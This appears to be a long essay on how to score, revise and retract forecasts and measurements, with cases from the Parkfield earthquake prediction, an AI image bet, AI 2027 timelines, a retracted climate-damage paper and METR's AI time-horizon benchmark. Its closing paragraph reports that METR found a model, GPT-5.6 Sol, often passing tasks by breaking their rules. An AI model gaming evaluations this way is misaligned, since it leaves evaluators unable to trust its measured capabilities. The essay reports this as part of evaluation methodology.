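Here T is the year and n is the earthquake's number, counting 1857 as the first. The line gives early 1988 for the seventh earthquake. The 95% interval extended 5.2 years either side, and Bakun and Lindh summarised their forecast as an earthquake before 1993. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), the forecast was the first earthquake prediction that the US national evaluation council had approved.

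The predicted earthquake did not happen. In October 1992, a shock below magnitude 5 triggered the highest alert level, meaning a 37% chance of the predicted earthquake within 72 hours, but it did not occur in that time. The first three questions are easy to answer because the date had passed and scientists had covered the area with instruments, so they could not have missed a magnitude 6 earthquake.

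Question 4 needs more care, because a vague forecast can still be scored as a miss if its criteria cover what actually happened. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue that the forecast was too vague in several important respects to count as an earthquake prediction, which might suggest recording it as void. But they also report that no significant earthquake occurred anywhere near Parkfield in the window. Nobody had to decide whether a slightly smaller or more distant earthquake would have counted, so the forecast is a miss.

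*Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, calls the missed forecast "sort of, but not exactly, a failure" because it had allowed a 5% chance of no earthquake. That is a fair comment on how much the miss proves, but the forecast is still classed as failed. Its Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

On 28 September 2004 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck the same section of the fault. *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic monitoring network (CISN), says that the forecast got some elements right, such as the place and the size, but that the timing "clearly failed". The 2004 rupture also ran from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to the previous three, and had no foreshock, whereas a magnitude 5 shock had come 17 minutes before the earthquakes of 1934 and 1966.

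Even if the 2004 earthquake had exactly repeated the 1966 one, the forecast would still have failed. Almost any seismologist would have expected another earthquake at Parkfield eventually, and Bakun and Lindh's forecast stood out because it gave a date. *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, a 1994 review for the US Geological Survey, reported that newer estimates clustered around a 10% chance per year. At that rate, the chance of an earthquake between the start of 1993 and September 2004 was about 70%. The newer estimates also made such an earthquake likely, so its occurrence does little to support the original forecast.

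CISN adds that the 2004 earthquake "was not late according to current models", which allow for much more irregular gaps between earthquakes. Those models can have their own dated entries. Classifying the outcome is separate from deciding whether to judge the theory less harshly because its prediction came true late.

### The image-generation bet: won, unwon and won again

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would learn to follow complicated instructions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 usually drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. For example, given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut.

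Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the bet's unusually exact terms. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his own count, Google's Imagen had managed three of the five prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced every human with a robot, and he made allowances for a robot that didn't look much like a farmer. After readers objected, professional raters at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, accepted only one of the images, a cat in a top hat. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

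The bet was still open at that point. Its terms called for testing the best model available on a particular day, so even three perfect pictures in 2022 would not have formally settled it. Alexander had withdrawn a claimed result but still stood by the forecast. Recording the bet as lost would have been as premature as his claim.

A separate prediction contest asked whether any AI would win the bet by the end of 2023, and prediction market users put the probability at 62%. In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer models and gave the better one a score of two out of five. The contest question therefore resolved to No, while the original bet, which used the same prompts but had a later deadline, stayed open.

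On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o got all five prompts right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted a slightly orange basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This time the date had come, the pictures were available to inspect, and the agreed judge had applied the terms, so the outcome was a hit.

The successful forecast covers only five prompts. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander has a strong case on the specifics of the bet, but objects to the suggestion that AI has mastered compositionality, which is roughly the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander himself reports that 4o still failed on a harder prompt involving a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper. The argument about compositionality can continue without anyone reopening the bet.

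### LiveCodeBench Pro: a score from an earlier set of problems

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what accuracy the best AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that takes problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, apparently reaching the experts' 2030 figure years early.

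In October 2026, almost three months of the year remain, so question 1 is already hard to answer. The score can settle the forecast now only if a result on any set of problems counts and no weaker result can replace it later. The institute takes this view. It acknowledges that scores on future sets may be lower, but says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

The institute ran the survey, so its reading of the question deserves weight. Oddly, though, that reading lets problems from 2025 determine the answer to a question about 2026, however hard the newer problems are. A panellist thinking of the problems in use at the end of 2026 would have been forecasting something different.

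The sample is also tiny. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% amounts to just over two problems. The commenter adds that when the panel made its forecasts, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. On that count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to the three already solved. If its real success rate is one in three, it would solve two or fewer problems on a new, equally hard set of 15 about 8% of the time.

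For now the entry should stay open, with 33% as a provisional reading. In January the judge will need the exact wording. If the best score on any set counts, the median forecast was far too low. If only the latest set counts, someone has to supply a score for it. And if the wording supports both readings equally well, the right verdict is void, even though nobody disputes what GPT-5.2 scored. (Since 14% was an estimate and not a threshold, a "miss" here would mean a large error.)

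None of this improves the panel's general reputation for predicting AI progress, because the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

### Do void outcomes give forecasters an escape?

No test or question is perfect, so a forecaster who is about to be wrong can nearly always find grounds for saying that the forecast was never tested, and those grounds can seem reasonable. For example, Bakun and Lindh's model assumed that stress built up steadily. In May 1983 a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck Coalinga, 40 km from Parkfield. According to the USGS review, it made part of the fault slip the wrong way and stopped small earthquakes there for slightly over a year. Someone could argue that Coalinga had overturned a key assumption, which is a reason to annul a question on Metaculus.

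But Bakun and Lindh published two years after the Coalinga earthquake, and they gave a 95% interval even though they wrote that its effect on the timing of the next Parkfield earthquake was unknown. More importantly, Metaculus's rule concerns assumptions in the question, and steady stress was an assumption of the theory that produced the date. If a false assumption in the theory could void a forecast, hardly any forecast would count as failed. A forecast is void only if the test itself was faulty, meaning that people can't observe the outcome or match it to the criteria.

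This kind of move is easier to spot if the judge has to give a written reason. The judge should state at which of the five questions the forecast dropped out, and give the evidence. "Coalinga disturbed the fault" does not answer any of them. The USGS review used the same facts properly, to explain the miss while still counting it as a miss. It called the model too simple and said that the forecast should have allowed for the chance that its assumptions were wrong.

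Someone other than the forecaster should judge the forecast. Alexander counted three successes among the Imagen pictures, enough to win his bet, but Surge AI's raters counted only one. It still matters which outsider judges, though.

Judgements of pictures vary even under exact terms. Alexander gave three out of five to pictures from Google's later model, Imagen 3, in December 2024, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post from about the same time, gave the model four. Judges can also be hard to reach. Alexander could not reach the head of Surge AI in late 2024, and it helped that the terms had named Gwern as a judge from the start.

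Outside judges are not always fully independent either. The national council that had endorsed the Parkfield forecast in 1985 also appointed the group that reviewed the forecast. The group still wrote of the "failure of this specific prediction", but it rejected the idea that the wider Parkfield research programme had failed.

Publishing the number of void predictions lets readers compare one record with another. If 30 of a forecaster's 100 predictions are void, against roughly 8 in 100 on Metaculus, readers have good reason to check the explanations. But a forecaster who voids only predictions that were about to fail could still have a normal count of 8 in 100. Each void entry should therefore also note whether the available evidence suggested the prediction would succeed or fail. If the voids are honest, some of them should be predictions that seemed likely to succeed.

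Pressure to keep the count of untested forecasts low would lead judges to answer Yes or No without the data they need, as Bosse and colleagues' AI resolver did.

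## Revising or retracting a forecast before its date

Bakun and Lindh's Parkfield forecast did not change before its window closed, so it was clear which version had failed. Many forecasters change their numbers before the date, and the record has to distinguish their reasons for doing so.

The forecaster in the earlier example gave an 80% chance in March that some model would score at least 70% on a coding test by the end of December. If the best new model scores only 40% in June and the forecaster lowers the estimate to 60%, this is an update, because nobody had the June score in March and 80% may have been sensible then. If no new score arrives, but the forecaster finds that a spreadsheet formula skipped a year of data and that the same method gives 60% once the formula is fixed, the change is a correction, because by the forecaster's own method 80% was already wrong when it was published.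 If the laboratory whose scores the forecaster used to draw the trend announces that they were faulty and has no replacements, the forecaster can only retract the 80% and tell readers to stop using it.

None of these changes is a miss, because December has not come, but readers should react to them differently. An update gives them no reason to distrust the forecaster's method. After a correction, they would be wise to check other numbers from the same spreadsheet. After a retraction, anyone who relied on the 80% has to find another basis for their work. An entry reading "80%, changed to 60% in June" could describe either the update or the correction, so each change needs its own line giving the date and cause.

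Forecasters also have a motive to present corrections as updates, because changing your mind on new evidence sounds better than fixing a spreadsheet error. To tell the two apart, a judge can ask what number the forecaster would have published in March with the information available then and no mistakes. If the answer is still 80%, the change is an update.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, often changes its forecasts in public. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this to happen, but its members' medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of having happened, were somewhat later.

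| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo explained that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, which is a plain update. At the end of December the group released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. Most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. That has more to do with rethinking the model than with new events, so it belongs on a separate line from the November change. In April 2026 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates earlier again, partly because METR's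 time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. (A correction to those horizons would therefore feed through to the medians as well.)

The second column of the table matters as much as the third because it shows which event each date refers to. An automated coder is an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company, and AGI is a broader and probably later achievement. "Around 2030" and "mid-2028" are forecasts of different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that Kokotajlo moved his date by nearly two years.

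Revising a forecast's date can hide a failure, even when each revision is honest. A forecaster might give a median date for some event of 2028 when asked in 2025, 2030 when asked in 2027, and 2032 when asked in 2029. If the log keeps only the latest median, the event is always three years away and no forecast ever comes due. Recording each dated median as a separate prediction means the first comes due at the end of 2028, regardless of later revisions.

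A median is awkward to test, though, because it amounts to a 50% forecast, which scores the same whether or not the event happens by that date. The log should therefore also record the dates by which the forecaster gave the event a 10% and a 90% chance. If the event hasn't happened by the 90% date, the Brier score is 0.81. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests a bias that the forecaster could have removed, because a forecaster who already uses all the available evidence can't know which way the next piece will move the forecast. Kokotajlo's medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they don't show such a run.

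*AI 2027* also made predictions for 2025, which changes to the medians can't affect because their date has passed. When the group graded them in early 2026, it found that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It later put the figure at "more like 75%". An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take about 37 months at 65% and 32 months at 75%. This conversion is rough because the scenario expects progress to speed up. The group graded its own predictions, so it would help if an outsider repeated the exercise. A changed grade needs a separate entry that records whether the data or the grading method changed.

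### A projection that nobody can check by waiting

Kokotajlo's medians can all be checked directly within a few years. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in *Nature* that April, projected that by mid-century average income would be 19% lower than it would have been without further climate change. Nobody will ever be able to check that projection as directly, because economists in 2049 will be able to measure income in the warmer world but will still have to estimate what it would have been otherwise. If the data behind such a projection are bad, someone has to discover that by examining them.

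All three researchers work at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that they used data for regions within countries, while most earlier work had used data for whole countries. They estimated how a change in a region's temperature or rainfall affects its growth in the same year and in later years, up to ten years later in their largest model. They added up the delayed effects to get the lasting damage from a change in climate, then applied that damage to climate projections to estimate the income lost by a chosen year.

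The forecast damage in mid-century was $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. With high emissions, the forecast loss by 2100 was about 62%. Critics quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows retractions, said this was roughly three times larger than similar earlier estimates.

### The Uzbekistan data

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University reran the analysis with one country removed at a time. According to the Daily Herald, each removal changed the result only slightly until they took out Uzbekistan. The data for Uzbekistan showed output falling by nearly 90% in 2000 and growing by over 90% in some regions in 2010. Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, contrasts this in its report *Nature* with World Bank figures, in which the country's yearly growth stayed between −0.2% and 7.7% for 40 years.

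PIK traced the first break to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports, and someone had converted them at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's own statistical agency, so the switch between sources looked like an economic collapse. (This doesn't explain the surge in 2010.)

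One small country could distort a global result because regression fits a line by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. A gap of 90 percentage points therefore counts 900 times as much as a gap of 3, and a few false crashes and booms can move the whole line if they happen to coincide with unusual weather.

The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that excluding Uzbekistan lowered the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%, and the loss for 2050 from 19% to 6%. But when Kotz and colleagues published their own revision in August 2025, the mid-century loss fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%.

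The two results differ because Bearpark and his colleagues only removed Uzbekistan, while Kotz and colleagues kept it, corrected its data, dropped growth figures that straddled a change of data source, and added a term to absorb economic trends unrelated to climate. PIK's summary gives a single figure for the combined effect of these changes. If correcting the Uzbek data alone would have lowered the estimated loss to about 6%, the other changes must have raised it most of the way back, and readers would want to know which of them did so and whether it was justified on other grounds. A log of the result after each change would show which ones raised the estimate.

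PIK adds that when it leaves Uzbekistan out of the revised analysis, the estimates fall within the main uncertainty range. This is little reassurance, because the range now starts at 6%.

### Regions that move together

Kotz and colleagues divided countries into regions, which gave them far more observations but perhaps not much more information. Schötz (2025), in a *Matters Arising* critique in *Nature*, examined the part of regional growth that the model left unexplained. Its average correlation was 0.65 between regions of the same country and about zero between regions of different countries. For example, when one Chinese province grew faster than the model predicted, the others usually did too.

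A standard formula gives a sense of the cost. If m regions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, then for estimating a simple average they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent regions. The data have about 20 regions per country, and with ρ at 0.65 those 20 are worth about 1.5. The loss is smaller when estimating the effect of weather, because weather varies within a country, but Kotz and colleagues had calculated their uncertainty as though regions were unrelated.

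Schötz redid the calculation, allowing for correlation between regions of the same country in any given year. Average temperature, the most important variable in the original paper, no longer had a statistically significant effect. Losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the original paper, but can't be told apart before 2100 in Schötz's version.

Kotz and colleagues accepted the point and widened the likely range for mid-century from 11–29% to 6–31%. Their new method allows correlation only between regions within 500 km of each other because the correlations "decay with distance", as PIK (2025) told Retraction Watch. Schötz replied that the correction had not resolved his objection, since regions that share an economy are correlated however far apart they are.

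His numbers support his argument. Regions of the same country have an average correlation of 0.65 when they are less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 when they are further apart. For regions in different countries, the figures are 0.17 and −0.02. Averaged over all pairs, correlation would fall with distance, but probably because most distant pairs are in different countries. Kotz and colleagues also calculated ranges with a 1,000 km limit and with regions grouped by country, so readers can see how much the range depends on this choice. Even so, the 6–31% range is probably too narrow.

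### From correction to retraction

*Nature* had already corrected the paper once, in July 2024, because some rows of data appeared as decimals instead of percentage points, an error that gave no reason to doubt the findings. In August 2025 Kotz and colleagues offered their new analysis as another correction. The online record, *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025), contains a note on the changes and a copy of the article with the alterations in blue. On 3 December they retracted the paper, acknowledging in the notice that the changes were "too substantial for a correction".

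The journal's earlier approval of the 19% estimate could hardly justify endorsing the revised figure of 17%. Although the headline number had moved by less than two points, the method behind it had changed, the uncertainty had grown, and no referee had examined the new version.

People have drawn very different lessons from the episode. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) states that "the core findings hold": the damage is substantial, exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, and falls hardest on poor regions. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* (2026) presents a similar view. The institute, part of a French business school, reports that its own estimates, made from other data, agree with the retracted ones in sign and order of magnitude.

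Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate research, calls the paper "fatally flawed". Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, reports that in Bearpark's recalculation the damage is not statistically different from zero at any point this century. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, criticizes the Associated Press for telling readers that the errors had only "slightly" overstated the loss. The criticism is fair, because the AP compared 19% with 17% and left out both the critics' 6% and the wider range. The size of the change depends on the measure even among PIK's own figures. Yearly damage in dollars fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, or about 16%, because more of the loss now falls on poor regions.

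The defenders have good grounds for saying that climate change can do serious economic harm even if this paper is wrong, but that claim must then rest on studies other than the retracted one. Agreement in "order of magnitude" is a loose standard, since 6% and 19% could both meet it. Other estimates may have similar weaknesses. In 2026 an academic and his doctoral student, Finbar Curtin, re-examined three well-known studies. They argue in Guided Civic Revival's *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that data of this kind cannot reliably show how large the total economic effect is. They stress that the true damage could be larger or smaller than people think. So the retraction does not support a low estimate of the damage either.

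### How central banks and other users responded

The most important user was the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors. It publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test how they would cope with climate risks. NGFS (2024) adopted the formula from Kotz and colleagues for Phase V, the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios. Projected losses of world output in 2050 rose from 2–5% in the previous edition to 7–15%.

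After the critiques appeared in August 2025, NGFS (2024) added a notice to its scenario page saying that the researchers had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This was the researchers' own assessment. A bank that read only the notice would not have learned that other economists had reduced the estimated mid-century loss to a third of its original size by excluding one country.

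On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) published a fuller statement. It named the two problems, told users to "be aware" of the retraction, and promised a new method in the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. NGFS (2025) also lists the outputs that depend on the retracted formula, by model and variable name, in a footnote to its cover note. The list is useful because a bank can check whether it used any of them. Pielke's advice to ignore all the Phase V results is too broad, since many of them, including those on the costs of moving to clean energy, never used the formula.

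The statement's weakness is that it neither tells users to stop using the affected numbers nor suggests a substitute. NGFS reminded them that its scenarios "are not forecasts", which is true, but a bank that sets money aside against a 15% loss has relied on the number whatever its label. NGFS listed no new long-term scenarios among its publications between April and late October 2026, so banks that needed a figure had by then gone almost eleven months without a replacement.

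The US Congressional Budget Office also cited the paper in December 2024, according to *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data* in The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet. Some users have since switched to the revised number. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of a report on climate risk for investors, gives the mid-century damage as 17%, with a range of 6–31%, "after data corrections".

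But the 17% figure has not passed peer review either. In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the institute took full responsibility for the error, thanked the critics by name and said the researchers would submit a new version. According to the notice in *Nature*, as quoted by Fox News, a link to any new version will be provided once it is published. No new version seems to have appeared by late October 2026.

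### What a retraction notice should contain

Journals already have procedures for much of this. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises academic publishers, recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that findings are unreliable, whether through honest error or misconduct. It recommends a correction when only a small part of an otherwise reliable paper is wrong. While the facts are unclear, a journal can publish an "expression of concern", a warning that the paper is under investigation. COPE recommends that retraction notices identify the paper, state the reason and who is retracting it, and be free to read.

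The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, recommends in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern* (2024) linking the notice and the paper to each other, starting the paper's title with "RETRACTED", and passing the same information to the databases people use to find papers. PIK's online archive takes a similar approach, marking the title "[retracted]" and keeping the original readable.

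Both sets of guidance are written for whole papers. A forecast or an estimate is a number that other people put into their own calculations, so its notice should also give the old value, the new value if there is one, what survives, and who is known to have relied on it. For the Kotz paper, such a notice could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is retracted, when and by whom | "The economic commitment of climate change", 3 December 2025, by all three researchers |
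| Old values | Mid-century income loss of 19% (range 11–29%); loss of about 62% by 2100 with high emissions |
| New value | None |
| Cause | Wrong currency conversion for Uzbekistan, 1995–1999; uncertainty too small because the analysis treated regions of a country as unrelated |
| What survives | No number. Other studies, not this one, have to support the general claim of substantial damage |
| Still in dispute | Whether the researchers' own reanalysis, which has not passed peer review, allows for enough correlation between regions |
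| Known users | NGFS Phase V scenarios (affected outputs listed separately); US Congressional Budget Office, December 2024; 168 citing papers |

Researchers should enter "none" in the "new value" field when they have no sound replacement. Entering the provisional 17% here would encourage people to substitute it for the old figure and carry on. The "what survives" field needs similar care, because researchers will naturally want to list their main conclusions there. They should include only what still follows from the parts of the work that nobody has faulted.

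Stating the precise cause of an error lets other people look for it elsewhere. That is useful here because, as Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* (2025) points out, the Stanford critics did not systematically check the rest of the data. Pielke's *A $28 Trillion Mistake* (2026) reports a similar break in the data of a different study of climate damage. When the data for Honduras switched to a new source in 2001, output in 14 regions appeared to jump by 76% to 395%. This is Pielke's own analysis, and he has invited the researchers to respond.

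### Citations after retraction

Even a good notice reaches few of the people who need it. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged that the paper had been retracted. Citations were worded much the same before and after a retraction, which suggests that most writers did not know about the retraction.

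Some of these writers may have finished their articles before the retraction, since an article can take a year or more to appear. But that delay can't explain what Schneider and colleagues (2020) found when they tracked citations of a clinical trial of a nutritional supplement, which a journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Researchers were still citing the trial 11 years later, and 107 of the 112 citations that Schneider and colleagues could check did not mention the retraction. Both studies concern medicine, and economists may behave differently, but they are probably not much more careful.

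The problem is probably worse for forecasts, because many users never cite the original. A bank that takes its loss estimates from the NGFS scenarios will cite NGFS, so a search for papers that cite Kotz and colleagues won't find it. Whoever retracts a number should write directly to the known users and ask them to warn their own users.

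## Correcting and withdrawing measurements of AI capability

The log has to give the cause of a change as well as the new number, because anyone who has quoted a benchmark score needs to know the cause to decide what to do with the old score. If the analysis contained a mistake, they can replace the old value with the corrected one. If the evaluators changed the test, the old value may still be right, but only for the old test. Some results have no trustworthy value under any scoring rule, and some tests contain faulty problems that push scores up or down.

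### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's time horizons went through several of these changes in the first half of 2026, and METR published enough detail for outsiders to follow them. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which combined two existing sets of tasks with 66 new short ones. The current suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model typically attempts every task eight times. For each model, METR fits a success curve with two parameters, the horizon h and the slope β.

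To choose them, METR's software looks for the curve under which the model's actual passes and failures would have been most likely. As METR sets out, this means maximising

L = Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, p is the success rate the curve predicts for it, and w is its weight, which is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

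The logarithms make the penalty for confident errors large. A failure adds 6.9 points where the curve predicted 99.9% success, but only 2.3 where it predicted 90%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the fitted curve, which also moves the point where it crosses 50%. METR tested this by fitting the curve as if Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical record was better than the real one, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve was much steeper.

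### A mistake in the curve fitting

The slope penalty that METR effectively removed on 3 March 2026 had made the software maximise 10L − β², where β is the slope, instead of L. Analysts often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep a fitted curve from following random noise. This one pulled every slope towards zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model is as likely to pass a ten-hour task as a ten-second one. METR now says that pulling the slope in that direction "was not well motivated". It fixed the mistake by raising the multiplier on L from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

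The penalty affected strong models most because of where their curves turn. The fitting procedure keeps the curve's average success rate equal to the model's actual average, so a flatter curve pivots around the middle of the tasks and not around its own 50% point. Suppose the pivot is at tasks of one hour, and a strong model passes 80% of those. With a slope of 0.60, its curve reaches 50% at 10.1 hours. With a slope of 0.56, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 11.9 hours, so a 7% change in the slope adds 18% to the horizon. (The example is invented, but METR's published horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6.)

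A model that passes half of the one-hour tasks has a one-hour horizon with either slope. A weak model that passes 20% of them reaches 50% on much shorter tasks, and flattening its curve lowers its horizon from about 6 minutes to 5. METR found this pattern in its real data, with a smaller effect on the models in between.

METR's correction lowered its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by about 17%, from around 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had published the original estimate on 20 February 2026, 11 days before the correction. The announcement, quoted in *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, gave a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), published on Planned Obsolescence by a writer who works at METR, gives the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

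The dated list of updates on METR's results page has one line about the mistake: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It doesn't include the affected models or their old values. A reader who noted 14.5 hours in February and came back in April would find 12 hours and could only guess that the correction explained the difference. METR later explained the mistake in detail, it publishes its analysis code and data, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the correction among the period's work. But readers shouldn't have to search for the explanation. The record of an analysis error should have one line per affected value, giving the old number, the new number, the cause and the direction of the error.

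### Mistakes and reasonable alternatives

METR also tried other ways of analysing the same results. Several of them move Opus 4.6's horizon further than the mistake did.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With the slope penalty | 14.5 hours |
| Without it (the corrected value) | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Allowing for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min, very uncertain |
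| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |

The fourth figure allows for errors in timing people. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest time estimates are therefore likely to be too high, which inflates the measured time horizons of the strongest models.

METR corrected the slope penalty because it saw no good reason for it. The other rows are choices on which competent analysts could disagree. There is a good case for using the same slope for every model, because this method predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any other METR tried. If METR adopts it, the log should record the change as a new version of the method rather than a correction, since letting slopes differ was not an error. Calling every improvement a correction would make old values look false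 even when they were sound, and would let critics judge a forecaster by a method that didn't exist when the forecast was made.

The alternatives belong next to the corrected value, as a note on how much it depends on the method. Most of them lower the horizons of recent models, so readers have some reason to think that 12 hours is too high. All the values in the table lie inside the 5.3 to 66 hour interval, but the interval is so wide that this is little evidence that the methods agree.

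### Changing the tasks

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

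Some of these changes were repairs, since most of the tasks METR removed or altered had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes. But METR also thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite.

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
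| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed. METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes because METR measured it differently, and the confidence interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes.

Putting values from the old and new suites on one trend line gives wrong growth rates. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. If a chart uses GPT-5's old value and Opus 4.5's new one, the ratio becomes 2.3, higher than on either suite. The opposite mix gives 1.35, lower than on either. These mixed ratios combine the difference between the models with the difference between the suites, and a reader of the chart can't separate them. METR re-measured only 14 of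 the 33 models in the old series, so anyone who collects the latest published value for each model will mix the two suites.

METR once joined the two series itself. It could not easily run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it combined their old values with the new ones to estimate a trend from 2019. It labelled the borrowed points, as anyone joining series should. The horizon doubled about every 196 days on both the joined series and the old one. Joining the series is defensible here because the trend line covers such a large range. In an earlier note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors wrote that it hardly matters for METR's long-run trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. From three seconds to 320 minutes is more than 12 doublings, and GPT-5's shift of 55% is about 0.6 of a doubling. An error of that size is tolerable over 12 doublings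 but not in a comparison of two recent models about one doubling apart.

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one, partly because the GPT-4 values dropped while those of recent models rose.

When two things change at once, the log should show the effect of each. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software, Vivaria, and the new software, Inspect. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. Taken at face value, the new software lowered its horizon by 7% and the new tasks then raised it by 19%, for the published net rise of 11%. Random variation between runs accounts for some of this, and the software did not affect all models alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software. Still, METR's comparison provides the kind of step-by-step account that was missing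 when Kotz and colleagues revised their climate projection.

When an instrument changes, its maintainers should publish a new version number, a list of the changes, and both values for every model tested on both versions. They should keep the old series available under its own name, and METR's results page offers the two separately. Anyone who quotes a number needs to give its version. For o3, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a horizon of around 110 minutes, while METR's January table gives 94 minutes on the old suite and 121 on the new. The January values are out of date because METR calculated them five weeks before it removed the slope penalty.

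### GPT-5.6 Sol: three readings and no estimate

Models sometimes pass a task by breaking its rules. METR normally counts such an attempt as a failure, and this choice makes little difference when such attempts are rare. But METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software, so the model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted those attempts.

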